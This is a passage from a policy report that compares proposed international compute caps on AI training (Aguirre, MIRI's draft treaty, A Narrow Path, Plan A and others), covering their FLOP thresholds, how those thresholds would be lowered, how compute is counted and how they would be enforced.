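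This division of labour depends heavily on the board. If the board never voted for a reduction, the limit under Dalrymple's rules would keep rising, and effective compute at the limit would grow 4.5-fold a year, compared with 3-fold under a fixed cap. Under Miotti and Wasil's draft, the limit stays the same when the responsible body fails to act. The board would also be reacting to discoveries, and companies keep many of theirs secret.

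Dalrymple defined what to count more carefully than Miotti and Wasil did. Dalrymple's proposal would weight each operation by its numerical precision, from 0.7 for a 4-bit multiplication to 1.2 for 16-bit and 1.33 for 64-bit. A run of 2×10^25 operations at 16 bits would count as 2.4×10^25. Developers would also have to add the compute used for any model that they fine-tuned or that produced some of their training data, and for that model's own inputs, back to before September 2021. A small model trained on GPT-4's output would thus have GPT-4's whole total added to its own. This would close a large loophole, because training on a bigger model's answers is one way to get more capability from less compute.

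Dalrymple gave no starting figure, so nobody can say how far below GPT-4 the limit would have been. Hausenloy and colleagues adopted the two thresholds and suggested 10^24 FLOP for their own ban, but they left out the daily rise. Dalrymple's aim has to be inferred from the rules and the post's title. The title, listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page, refers to a "lab leak" accident during training. The rules would let AI advance beyond its 2023 level, but only in small steps, with inspectors in the room while a developer takes each one.

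| Design | Limit for companies (FLOP) | Limit for everyone (FLOP) | Company limit relative to GPT-4 | Lowering provision | Efficiency assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, draft treaty with Wasil | 10^24 | 10^24 | 1/20 | Review at least yearly; a later agency may adjust or lift the cap | Less compute needed over time, no rate |
| Miotti and Wasil, *Taking control* | 10^24 | None for MAGIC | 1/20 | MAGIC updates the limit | New techniques, no rate |
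| Bilge | 10^23 | 2.5×10^25 | 1/200 | None described by Scholefield and colleagues | None described |
| Dalrymple | No figure | No figure; exceptions by vote | Unknown | Expert vote after a discovery; otherwise a small daily rise | Discoveries reduce the compute needed, no rate |

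## Why do some proposals start above the largest models of their day?

In 2023, Tolga Bilge and Andrea Miotti each wanted to cap companies' training runs far below GPT-4's compute. In October 2024 they and two co-authors published *A Narrow Path*. Its April 2025 edition bans training from 10^27 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of international proposals (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That is fifty times GPT-4's estimated compute. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the 2023 pause letter, had chosen the same threshold a month earlier, when no developer was known to have used that much compute. Both plans can start so high because they rely mainly on licences, liability and bans on particular capabilities, with the compute cap as a last line of defence.

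### Two hard limits

Aguirre sets out his cap in *How to not build AGI*, the eighth chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025). He separates AI development that states must prohibit from development they must manage. What he wants prohibited is mainly a runaway to superintelligence, and he wants the definitions for it to be as crisp as possible, so he uses a FLOP count.

Countries that host AI systems would forbid any model output that took more than 10^27 FLOP of total compute to produce. They would also forbid running a model at more than 10^20 FLOP/s, because current models can gain a lot of capability from extra computation while they answer. Developers would have to report at or above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100 chips, so the 10^20 FLOP/s limit corresponds to about 100,000 chips.

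The only reason he gives for 10^27, in a footnote, is that it was more compute than had been used to train any system at the time. He adds that a larger or smaller number might be justified once researchers better understand how capability scales with compute. So he based the figure on the largest training runs as of early 2025, not on an estimate of how much compute superintelligence would need.

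Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to stop AGI from causing serious harm unless the limit is quite low. Below the cap, he relies mainly on liability. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm, even if no one could prove fault. They could avoid this liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that its compute is below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human add five risk tiers. A system strong in all three properties would need approval before training and a safety case before release. Only the top tier, for models above either cap, would be forbidden outright, until states agree internationally to lift the cap.

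Aguirre proposes introducing the limits in stages. The US government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, then set up a register of large runs and security requirements for chips within about a year. The United States, China and other countries able to make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would agree compute limits with the signatories, and could later lower them "to compensate for better algorithms" or raise them if this were safe, for example with provable guarantees of safety. Aguirre gives no rate, timetable or voting rule for either change.

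### What counts toward 10^27 FLOP

The appendixes define training compute as any computation that could have changed the finished model, including the preparation of its data. If another AI model produced some of that data, the compute used to train that model counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. Fine-tuning adds to the original model's total. The total for a distilled model, which is a small model that learns from a larger one's answers, includes the larger model's compute as well as its own.

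If a company spends 10^24 FLOP training a small model on answers from Grok 4, the new model's total is about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is half the cap, though the company's own run used only a thousandth of the cap. If the company used answers from two different models of Grok 4's size, it would reach the cap before its own run began. Dalrymple's 2023 proposal has a similar rule, which Aguirre credits. But Dalrymple counts compute back to a fixed date, while Aguirre stops counting at a significant human change to the data. Under Aguirre's rule, a developer could hire people to edit machine-written data and then argue about what "significant" means.

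This way of counting should keep the cap effective for longer. Some apparent gains in efficiency come from small models that learned from large ones, and under Aguirre's rules, learning from a larger model doesn't lower the compute counted. The rules are more lenient about experiments. If a company trains many trial models and people discard most of them, the discarded runs don't count toward the one it keeps. A company could therefore use unlimited compute to search for better algorithms, as long as no single run broke the cap. On a strict reading, though, the exemption covers only trials that people reject, so a search in which an AI model picks the winner would count in full.

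Because Aguirre's cap covers outputs as well as training, every reduction could also make it illegal to run models that developers had trained lawfully, a consequence he does not discuss. If the agency lowered the limit to 4×10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 would have to go offline. Exempting older models would do little harm, since a reduction that only offsets better algorithms leaves new models about as capable as the old limit allowed. Without an exemption, the agency would face resistance from every company with a model between the old and new limits.

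### How the figure rose from 10^25

The first version of the essay, Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), used GPT-4 as its reference point. Aguirre rounded that model's compute to 10^25 FLOP and suggested that this number might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. He also noted that it happens to roughly match thirty years of computation by a human brain. Some estimates put the brain at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, and the higher speed gives about 10^25 FLOP over that time.

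That version left the limit unspecified, as "N yottaFLOP" (a yottaFLOP is 10^24 FLOP), but its "Gate" was close to the frontier at the time. Aguirre thought society could probably manage AI as long as it stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of 2023, and proposed keeping it at that level indefinitely. The agency could only raise the limit. The 2024 revision added the power to lower it to account for better algorithms. It also gave the first specific figures, an example limit of 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for running a model.

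By March 2025 the training limit was ten times higher again, and the speed limit was 10,000 times higher. The arrival of models that reason at length before they answer may explain the increase in the speed limit. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test, where a competent person needs perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's speed, o3 would have to run at about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the new limit. The original GPT-4 needed only about 3×10^15 FLOP/s to produce text at the speed of human thought, so the new limit would allow some 33,000 copies of it to run at that speed.

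To offset algorithmic progress, the limit would have had to fall. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, about 3×10^24 FLOP in March 2025 could do what 10^25 FLOP did in November 2023. The limit Aguirre proposed in March 2025 was 340 times the lower figure. He had good reason to raise it, because developers had already gone well past 10^25 FLOP and a cap at that level would have outlawed existing products. But with no agreement to hold it in place, the proposed limit rose as developers trained larger models.

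### A rate from image recognition

Aguirre's 2.5-fold rate comes from a study of image recognition, where the compute needed for a given performance fell by that factor each year. Since the first version of Keep the Future Human, he has warned that if the same held for the most capable AI systems, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

At that rate of algorithmic progress, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to 4×10^26 after one year and to about 10^25 after five to hold effective compute steady. By then it would have reached Aguirre's own reporting threshold. If the agency left the cap unchanged for those five years, a developer at the limit could train a model that would have taken almost 10^29 FLOP at the start.

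Image recognition is a weak guide to general-purpose models, and Aguirre makes the inference only conditionally. His essay also gives a figure for language models, but for running them rather than training them. He cites an NVIDIA brochure suggesting that Llama 405B, an open model comparable to GPT-4, can keep up with human thought at about 3×10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of what GPT-4 had needed at most two years earlier. The speed limit therefore has the same problem as the training limit, perhaps more severely.

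Aguirre also expects cheaper hardware to be a problem for the caps. The price of the same performance has fallen by about 30% a year, and in the earlier versions he estimated that a top consumer graphics card could reach the limit of 10^16 FLOP/s in about a decade. The 2025 limit is much higher, and the same trend would take about 35 years to reach it. Even so, he expects the caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade, and less relevant unless states tighten them. He claims that they would provide "valuable time".

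### The same number in *A Narrow Path*

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight proposals. Only four contain a definite compute ban, two at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. They list *A Narrow Path* as setting a ban above 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s and requiring licences from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s. Its training thresholds match Aguirre's, and its speed thresholds are a tenth of his.

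*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a ControlAI brief for governments, describes the licensing scheme. A developer would need a licence to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to present plans for reducing risk, including how to shut down a dangerous system. Data centres and cloud providers above 10^17 FLOP/s, or roughly 100 H100 chips, would need a licence to operate, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that add no significant capability. National regulators would issue all three licences, which fits the first of the plan's three phases, when countries should take immediate measures. International institutions come in the second phase.

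The brief bases its bans on capability and leaves out the ban at 10^27 FLOP. Regardless of model size, regulators would prohibit superintelligence, AI systems that lack a safety case, systems that can escape their designated environment, and the use of AI to improve other AI. An AI Safety Board, advised by a scientific group, would define the thresholds for licences, but ControlAI mentions no schedule for changing them and no allowance for better algorithms.

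This is a serious gap in a plan that aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Algorithmic progress of 2.5-fold a year would compound to a factor of about 90 million over that time. Progress might well slow long before then, and the ban on AI that improves AI would help if regulators could enforce it. But people would still be free to look for better algorithms, and one reader of the plan thought its main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does little to stop them.

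Aguirre regards *A Narrow Path* as the stricter plan because it routes all frontier development through one international body. He writes in *Keep the Future Human* that he would endorse it too, but that it needs even more political will.

| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | Duties start at | Lowering provision | Efficiency assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's essay, 2023 | Left open; reference point 10^25 | Left open; examples use 10^16 | A hundredth of the ban | None; agency may raise the limit | 2.5-fold a year, from image recognition |
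| Aguirre's essay, 2024 | 10^26 (example) | 10^16 | 10^25 FLOP | Agency may lower or raise | Same |
| Aguirre's essay, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Agency may lower or raise | Same |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | A board defines the licensing thresholds | None in ControlAI's brief |

### The case for starting high

If a cap of 10^27 FLOP had taken effect in early 2025, no company would have had to withdraw a product, whereas Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would have made it illegal even to keep a copy of GPT-4. Governments should find it easier to agree on a limit that doesn't yet require anyone to give anything up, particularly if each worries that a rival will get to superintelligence first. Aguirre also thinks verification would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, because one firm makes the machines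 that etch advanced chips and another manufactures the vast majority of the chips.

A high cap is also easier to police. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Using Aguirre's conversion, 10,000 such chips perform about 10^19 FLOP/s. A data centre just small enough to escape notice would therefore need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only about 28 hours to reach 10^24. The advantage of a high cap is smaller against a state that hides its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would reach 10^27 FLOP in under four months. The advantage also shrinks as the cap falls. If a cap starts at 10^27 FLOP and falls 2.5-fold a year, after five years the smaller data centre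 would need only 12 days to reach it.

A high first cap could also set a precedent for a stricter one. Aguirre has argued since 2023 that the procedures and monitoring systems built for a first cap would be invaluable for a more durable one. States could start with a limit that imposes little burden, get the inspections and chip controls working, and tighten the limit later.

### The case against

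That last argument assumes that states will be willing to tighten the limit once it starts to restrict companies. A cap lowered at the 2.5-fold rate would have dropped below Grok 4's training compute about nine months after March 2025. It would then have first restricted companies that had just spent heavily on models of that size, and they would have lobbied against it. A low cap requires the largest sacrifice at the start, when the political will that produced the agreement is presumably strongest.

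The cap does not slow a developer down until the developer reaches it. A company whose largest model used 10^25 FLOP would need almost three years to reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP if its training compute grew 5-fold a year, the recent trend for frontier models. In that time better algorithms would add another factor of about 14, so its effective compute would grow roughly 1,400-fold, even though the agreement is meant to prevent dangerous AI. At the same growth rate, a leading company that starts at half the cap would reach it in about five months, after which its rivals could catch up. If outside estimates are right that the largest models of 2026 used about 1.3×10^27 FLOP, the frontier passed the cap within two years of its publication.

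A lower starting cap would delay developers by years. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty puts the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Even if nobody lowered that limit, developers would need about seven and a half years of algorithmic progress, at 2.5-fold a year, to reach the effective compute that a cap of 10^27 FLOP permits on its first day.

Whether those years matter depends on how much compute superintelligence takes, which nobody knows. If it takes far more than 10^27 FLOP with present methods, a high cap can prevent it for a while with very little downside, provided the agency then lowers the cap on time. If it takes less, the cap won't prevent it, and prevention depends on the liability rules and licences that apply below the cap. Aguirre was more worried about this in 2023, when he wrote that a tenfold difference in training compute could be like the difference between a 3-year-old and a 30-year-old.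 The cap he chose in 2025 is 100 times higher than the level where he had first placed the Gate.

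## Why do research groups propose starting below the frontier?

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. The non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sees this as a reason to start much lower than Aguirre, who set his cap just above the largest known training runs. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, the figure Miotti and Wasil chose in 2023. Miotti and Wasil relied on lowering the cap later to keep up with better algorithms, but MIRI would also ban most of the research that produces them.

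### Three limits on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that other countries would join. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. An Executive Council, at first with only the two countries as members, would supervise it. The draft has three limits:

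- Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal.
- Post-training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal. This covers any further training of a finished model, and all training of models that already existed when the agreement began.
- Training above 10^22 FLOP needs approval in advance.

To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code, give officials supervised access to all the data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both be on site, and either could refuse approval. The developer could use only methods from a whitelist kept by the technical body, which could also pause the run if the model showed worrying capabilities.

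Unlike Miotti and Wasil, MIRI would let people keep using existing models of any size. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so nobody could stop people from running those, but governments could stop large modifications. The post-training limit is 10^23 FLOP, which is 1% of the compute used to train a 10^25 FLOP model. According to Heim and Koessler, later training usually adds about 1% to the total, so a company could still give a model of that size a normal round of refinement with the inspectors' approval.

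The draft also defines FLOP better than Miotti and Wasil's treaty, which counts only 32-bit operations. Developers would count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. But the draft's definitions lack Aguirre's rule for models that learn from other models. If a company trains a small model on Grok 4's answers, only the small model's own training counts. Above 10^22 FLOP, the inspectors would at least see where the data came from.

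### Who could change the limits

The draft has no schedule or formula for lowering the cap. Under Article III, the technical body proposes changes through the Director-General, and any member of the Executive Council can veto them. The Director-General can change a limit immediately "in the case where inaction poses a security risk". An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and any member can block that approval. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again.

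It is also unclear whether an ordinary change takes effect if a government stays silent. Article III has the technical body "propose" changes, which suggests that both governments must agree. Article XIV lets the body change definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands unless someone objects. The difference is important for a cap that may need frequent reductions, so a real treaty would have to settle it.

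The technical body would get its evidence by testing models trained under the agreement, which Article XIII allows. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP kept getting better, the body would know that algorithms were still improving, and by roughly how much. The council would also hold a review conference every three years and could amend the articles themselves by consensus.

Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it makes tightening them just as hard. If algorithms improve, either Washington or Beijing can keep the cap from being lowered. Adding members to the council would make lowering it even harder, since each would bring another veto.

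The technical body may also grant exceptions, subject to the same veto. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exempt run may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and the draft sets no upper limit for it. A large training run could be mislabeled as a safety evaluation, though either of two mutually suspicious rivals could veto the exception.

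An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It describes its numbers as best guesses. MIRI kept all three FLOP limits in the November draft and in its May 2026 summary, but the November draft changed who can refuse permission. Under *Article IV* of the website version, a developer could begin a monitored run if the international agency had not responded within 30 days, unless the agency had asked for more time. The November draft requires written approval from both countries' inspectors. Exceptions used to need a two-thirds majority of the Executive Council, but now the technical body can grant them and any single council member can veto them. The agency would have kept the details of declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas the new technical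 body would share them with both governments. The November draft also adds the whitelist. MIRI thus moved power from a central agency to the two countries whose cooperation it needs most.

### Why 10^24 FLOP

MIRI explains its figure in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe, but nobody knows how advanced that is.

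Scaling laws, the best-known forecasting tool, don't help much. They predict how a model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as training compute rises. Companies use them to forecast a large model's loss from small experiments. But loss doesn't directly measure whether a model can design a weapon or do AI research. Forecasters would have to link it to some test, and then show that the test reflects real-world ability. Scaling laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, while both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks the forecasts might become reasonably good if a halt stopped that progress, but that would be too late for choosing the starting limit.

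MIRI also doubted that there was much safe room above the frontier, because it thought the frontier models of late 2025 might be close to dangerous capabilities. Companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. There was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI development inside the companies, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Like Häggström, MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog near a cliff, and it favors braking hard.

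Another reason to start below the frontier is the delay before any agreement takes effect, which MIRI assumed would be one to two years. MIRI cites Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that the trend in newer data appears to be "much faster". At the threefold rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much when the agreement took effect as 3×10^24 to 9×10^24 FLOP did when MIRI wrote. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from August 2025, took about 5×10^24. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, though well below the compute used for these models, would therefore permit models about as good by the time it applied.

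A low start also buys time afterwards. If the frontier is at F FLOP, the cap at C0 and the efficiency rate is g, a developer at an unchanged cap matches the frontier after

t = log(F/C0) / log(g)

years. For Grok 4 and a cap of 10^24 FLOP, F/C0 is 500, so this takes 5.7 years at threefold a year and 2.7 years at tenfold. With a cap at the frontier, t is zero. The margin gives a slow agency time to notice a change and react, and this seems to me the best argument for starting low even if today's frontier models are harmless.

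MIRI gave less weight to ease of monitoring, which favours a higher cap, though it did consider that hobbyists are unlikely to reach 10^22 FLOP by accident. It also notes that people with other aims might want a different limit. Someone worried about unemployment, for example, might want to stop any improvement over existing models. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, and it proposes a cap below the frontier only because it can't tell how far above the frontier the danger begins.

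The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. MIRI asks for less in one respect, since companies could keep selling access to their existing models. But they would have to give up the next generation of models, on which they have been spending most of their money.

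### Restricting research so that the cap can stay put

MIRI expects that a halt may have to last decades. A cap cut to a third of its level each year to offset algorithmic progress would become unenforceable much sooner, as would the falling ceiling that Yudkowsky wanted. Starting at 10^24 FLOP, the cap would reach the 10^22 monitoring limit in 4.2 years. Scher and colleagues warn that, at this rate of progress, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, that governments might be unable to monitor them, and that trying to do so would be morally undesirable.

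Article VIII therefore targets g itself. It restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper in compute;
- methods for spreading training across many sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the FLOP limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research, or provide chips for it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

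If these rules reduced the efficiency rate from 3 to 1.2, the cap would need to fall only to 1.6×10^23 FLOP over ten years, which even a slow procedure could manage. The 1.2 figure is illustrative, and MIRI does not estimate how much progress would continue.

Besides steady yearly gains, MIRI is concerned about inventions that sharply reduce the compute needed in a single jump. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' worth of average progress. A regulator that lowered the cap on a fixed schedule would be unprepared for another such jump, whereas a research ban might prevent it. People might also develop a completely different approach to AI that needs far less compute than deep learning, and a FLOP limit based on today's methods would offer little protection against it. Humans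 learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests to MIRI that much more efficient methods exist and that someone could find them.

Ideas are much harder to monitor than chips. MIRI argues that monitoring AI research is feasible mainly because so few people do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might catch a large secret programme, but MIRI concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers could be hard to detect.

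The whitelist is a second check. Someone who secretly invents a better training method still can't lawfully use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP, because inspectors compare the code with the list. They could try it in smaller runs, which nobody inspects.

MIRI admits it is betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts, and that illegal research will not make 10^22 FLOP enough. If the first bet is right, the hundredfold gap between the two limits would take 4.2 years to close even if secret research continued at the full threefold annual rate, and far longer if the ban works moderately well. The first bet has no such margin, because the agreement would permit runs of 10^24 FLOP from its first day.

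MIRI's draft would let people keep running existing models, which looks riskier now than when MIRI wrote it. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence research just by being run. They wrote that if developers trained a model that could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Amodei's November 2026 waiting period, before companies may use a new model in AI research, presupposes that how companies use models has begun to matter. An agreement signed today would probably need the more intrusive controls that MIRI hoped to avoid.

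### Too low, too strict, or impossible to enforce

One reader of MIRI's explanation noted that the EU's threshold is ten times higher than the proposed cap and California's is a hundred times higher. Policymakers who don't yet think a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is worth regulating are unlikely to ban it. The same reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen their figures for political reasons, and one of the drafters agreed that MIRI's safety analysis could add something there.

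The gap is even larger than the difference between the numbers, because those thresholds only trigger duties, and a ban would normally be set higher, as Aguirre's is. Under MIRI's cap, no new model could reach the EU threshold without a special exception. Governments would have to change their minds a great deal to adopt that cap, though this doesn't show that 10^24 is the wrong figure for preventing superintelligence.

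Other readers objected to MIRI's limit on hardware. To stop people from training large models in secret, Article V requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. One reader calculated that 16 chips would need almost 2,000 years to repeat the largest training run of that time, and suggested a limit of 64 chips. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, 64 chips would need about 50 years.

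A drafter replied that algorithms had improved by much more than tenfold over the past 50 years, and that chips training with 8-bit numbers run about twice as fast as the reader assumed. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes just over two years. MIRI also wants to stop training runs of 10^24 FLOP, not only those as large as Grok 4's. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and 64 would take six months, so the stricter limit makes sense if the cap does.

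I find the opposite worry more serious, that 16 chips is too few to enforce. MIRI itself says that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably, and Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips. Their timetable for finding clusters roughly matches how long each size would need to break the cap:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Authorities register it by |
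|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Article V goes further and gives countries 120 days to register every covered cluster. If the technical body cut the cap to a third, each of these clusters would reach it in a third of the time, and a hidden cluster of 100 chips could exceed the cap in 39 days.

Another reader thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours of work for one H100, is enough for superintelligence. No government could enforce a cap that low, so this reader wanted a plan that does not depend on one. Every compute cap has this problem. MIRI's research restrictions partly address it, because governments would not need such a low cap if nobody discovered how to build superintelligence with so little compute. But the restrictions are the least finished part of the draft. The technical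 body would decide what counts as restricted research, and one of the drafters conceded that the group did not yet have good answers about the details.

### Recalibrating a ceiling with tests

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but they say more about how to revise the limit than where to start it. They mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling from other regulatory proposals, without committing to a figure. They accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, so they recommend an expert panel that meets regularly and regulators who can change the limit quickly, as the European Commission can without a full vote in Parliament.

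They also suggest how the experts might choose the new threshold. Evaluators would run a broad set of capability tests, and the regulator would lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. Under this rule, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have fallen to about 1.7×10^24 because DeepSeek-V3 outperformed GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute.

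This comes close to measuring g directly, and it needs no forecast. But it only works after somebody has trained the more efficient model, which in this example took 21 months. Developers would also have a reason to hide their best work, because an impressive result from a small model would lead to a lower limit for everyone. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and they leave open which tests to use.

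Their enforcement proposals could make a cap easier to lower. Under offline licensing, a chip stops or slows sharply once it has used a fixed budget of FLOP, and its owner must get a new licence to continue. Regulators could presumably lower the cap by issuing smaller budgets, without replacing any chips. A firmware version could be ready within a year, though a well-funded actor might break it. Sturdier tamper-proof modules need several years of research. With either version, a developer could split a large run into many small ones that each stay within budget, so someone would have to link the records from different chips to detect this.

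### Pausing when an audit fails

Scholefield and colleagues end their review of treaty proposals with a treaty of their own, which the Existential Risk Observatory supports. Government AI safety institutes would choose the compute threshold, for which the proposal gives no FLOP figure, and decide how to count compute. They would revise both when necessary and could add other measures to the threshold. A developer training a model above the threshold would have to let the institutes examine the model at intervals during training and pass separate audits of its own security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to make sure development stopped.

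In this report's terms, this is a regulated threshold with a conditional ban attached, so nobody needs to guess in advance how much compute is dangerous. As with the EU's threshold, lowering it late does less harm than lowering a cap late. The institutes could also set the initial threshold well below the frontier without burdening developers much, because crossing it only leads to an inspection.

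Audits are a weak safeguard. Scholefield and colleagues call evaluation an immature science and quote the UK's AI institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. MIRI thinks a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists, so a test after training may come too late. Testing at intervals during training reduces this problem, but only if the dangerous capability appears gradually enough for someone to catch it. Unlike Bilge, or Miotti and Wasil, MIRI makes no exception to its cap for an international laboratory.

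### Plan A and the case for continuing to scale

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 recommendation relies on a capability limit. Its scenario *AI 2040*, also called "Plan A", describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of chips and let AI advance rapidly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they would pause at models on the level of human geniuses and use the time for alignment research. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, adds that governments would monitor data centres to restrict dangerous new training runs, and would also limit how quickly companies can add computing capacity.

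Plan A's approach to algorithmic research is almost the opposite of MIRI's. It calls for "total research transparency", in which countries let each other see all their AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the "beating heart" of the plan, because regulators would base their decisions on what they see. Transparency would probably leave g high, and might raise it for companies that are behind. But it would solve two problems that secrecy creates for a compute cap, because regulators would know g, and g would be about the same for every developer. MIRI's ban should lower g, but any progress that continued would be illegal and therefore hidden.

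| Proposal | Limit on training | Who may change it | Efficiency assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, earlier draft | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | International agency's secretariat | Not stated in Article IV |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Same; approval needed from 10^22 | Technical body, subject to veto; 30-day emergency changes | About threefold a year, perhaps much faster |
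| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP as an example | Expert panel and regulators, guided by tests | Compute needed falls, no rate |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No figure; pause if risk is unacceptable | AI safety institutes | Compute needed falls, no rate |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Pause at human-genius-level models | The United States and China | Visible through shared research |

Supporters of Plan A argue that a ban on AI research would also slow alignment research, since stronger models make better research assistants and better subjects for experiments. They doubt that an agreement would survive for decades, and say that such regimes often broke down in their war games. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AIs may be unable to solve the alignment problem, and may themselves be neither aligned nor controllable. Making the AIs more capable would improve their chances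 of solving it but increase the danger. So the choice of starting point depends a good deal on whether people can safely get useful work out of models well above the present frontier. If they can, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would rule out the best available help, but if they can't, developers under Plan A would spend the early 2030s building the systems that MIRI wants to prevent.

A pause can also leave the world worse off if it ends badly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that chips may pile up during a pause like "dry tinder", so that AI advances faster and more dangerously afterwards. Dalrymple's daily increases were meant to avoid a similar jump. MIRI's agreement carries this risk because it allows chip production to continue while capping training far below what developers' hardware could do. Article VI lets the Executive Council limit the number of AI chips made each year,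 but both governments would have to agree to use that power.

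## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Published estimates range from about twofold to 60-fold a year. The proposals that give a rate rely on two of the older and slower estimates. Aguirre's 2.5-fold comes from image recognition, and MIRI's threefold comes from language models published up to 2023. Newer studies mostly find faster progress, but only some measure the rate a falling cap has to keep up with.

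### The two studies behind the proposals

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to see how much compute newer methods need to match an old result. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition by rebuilding 15 open-source models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI points out in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that the answer depends heavily on the target. An old method can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so algorithms seem to matter little, but it might need far more compute to reach a hard target, so algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress.

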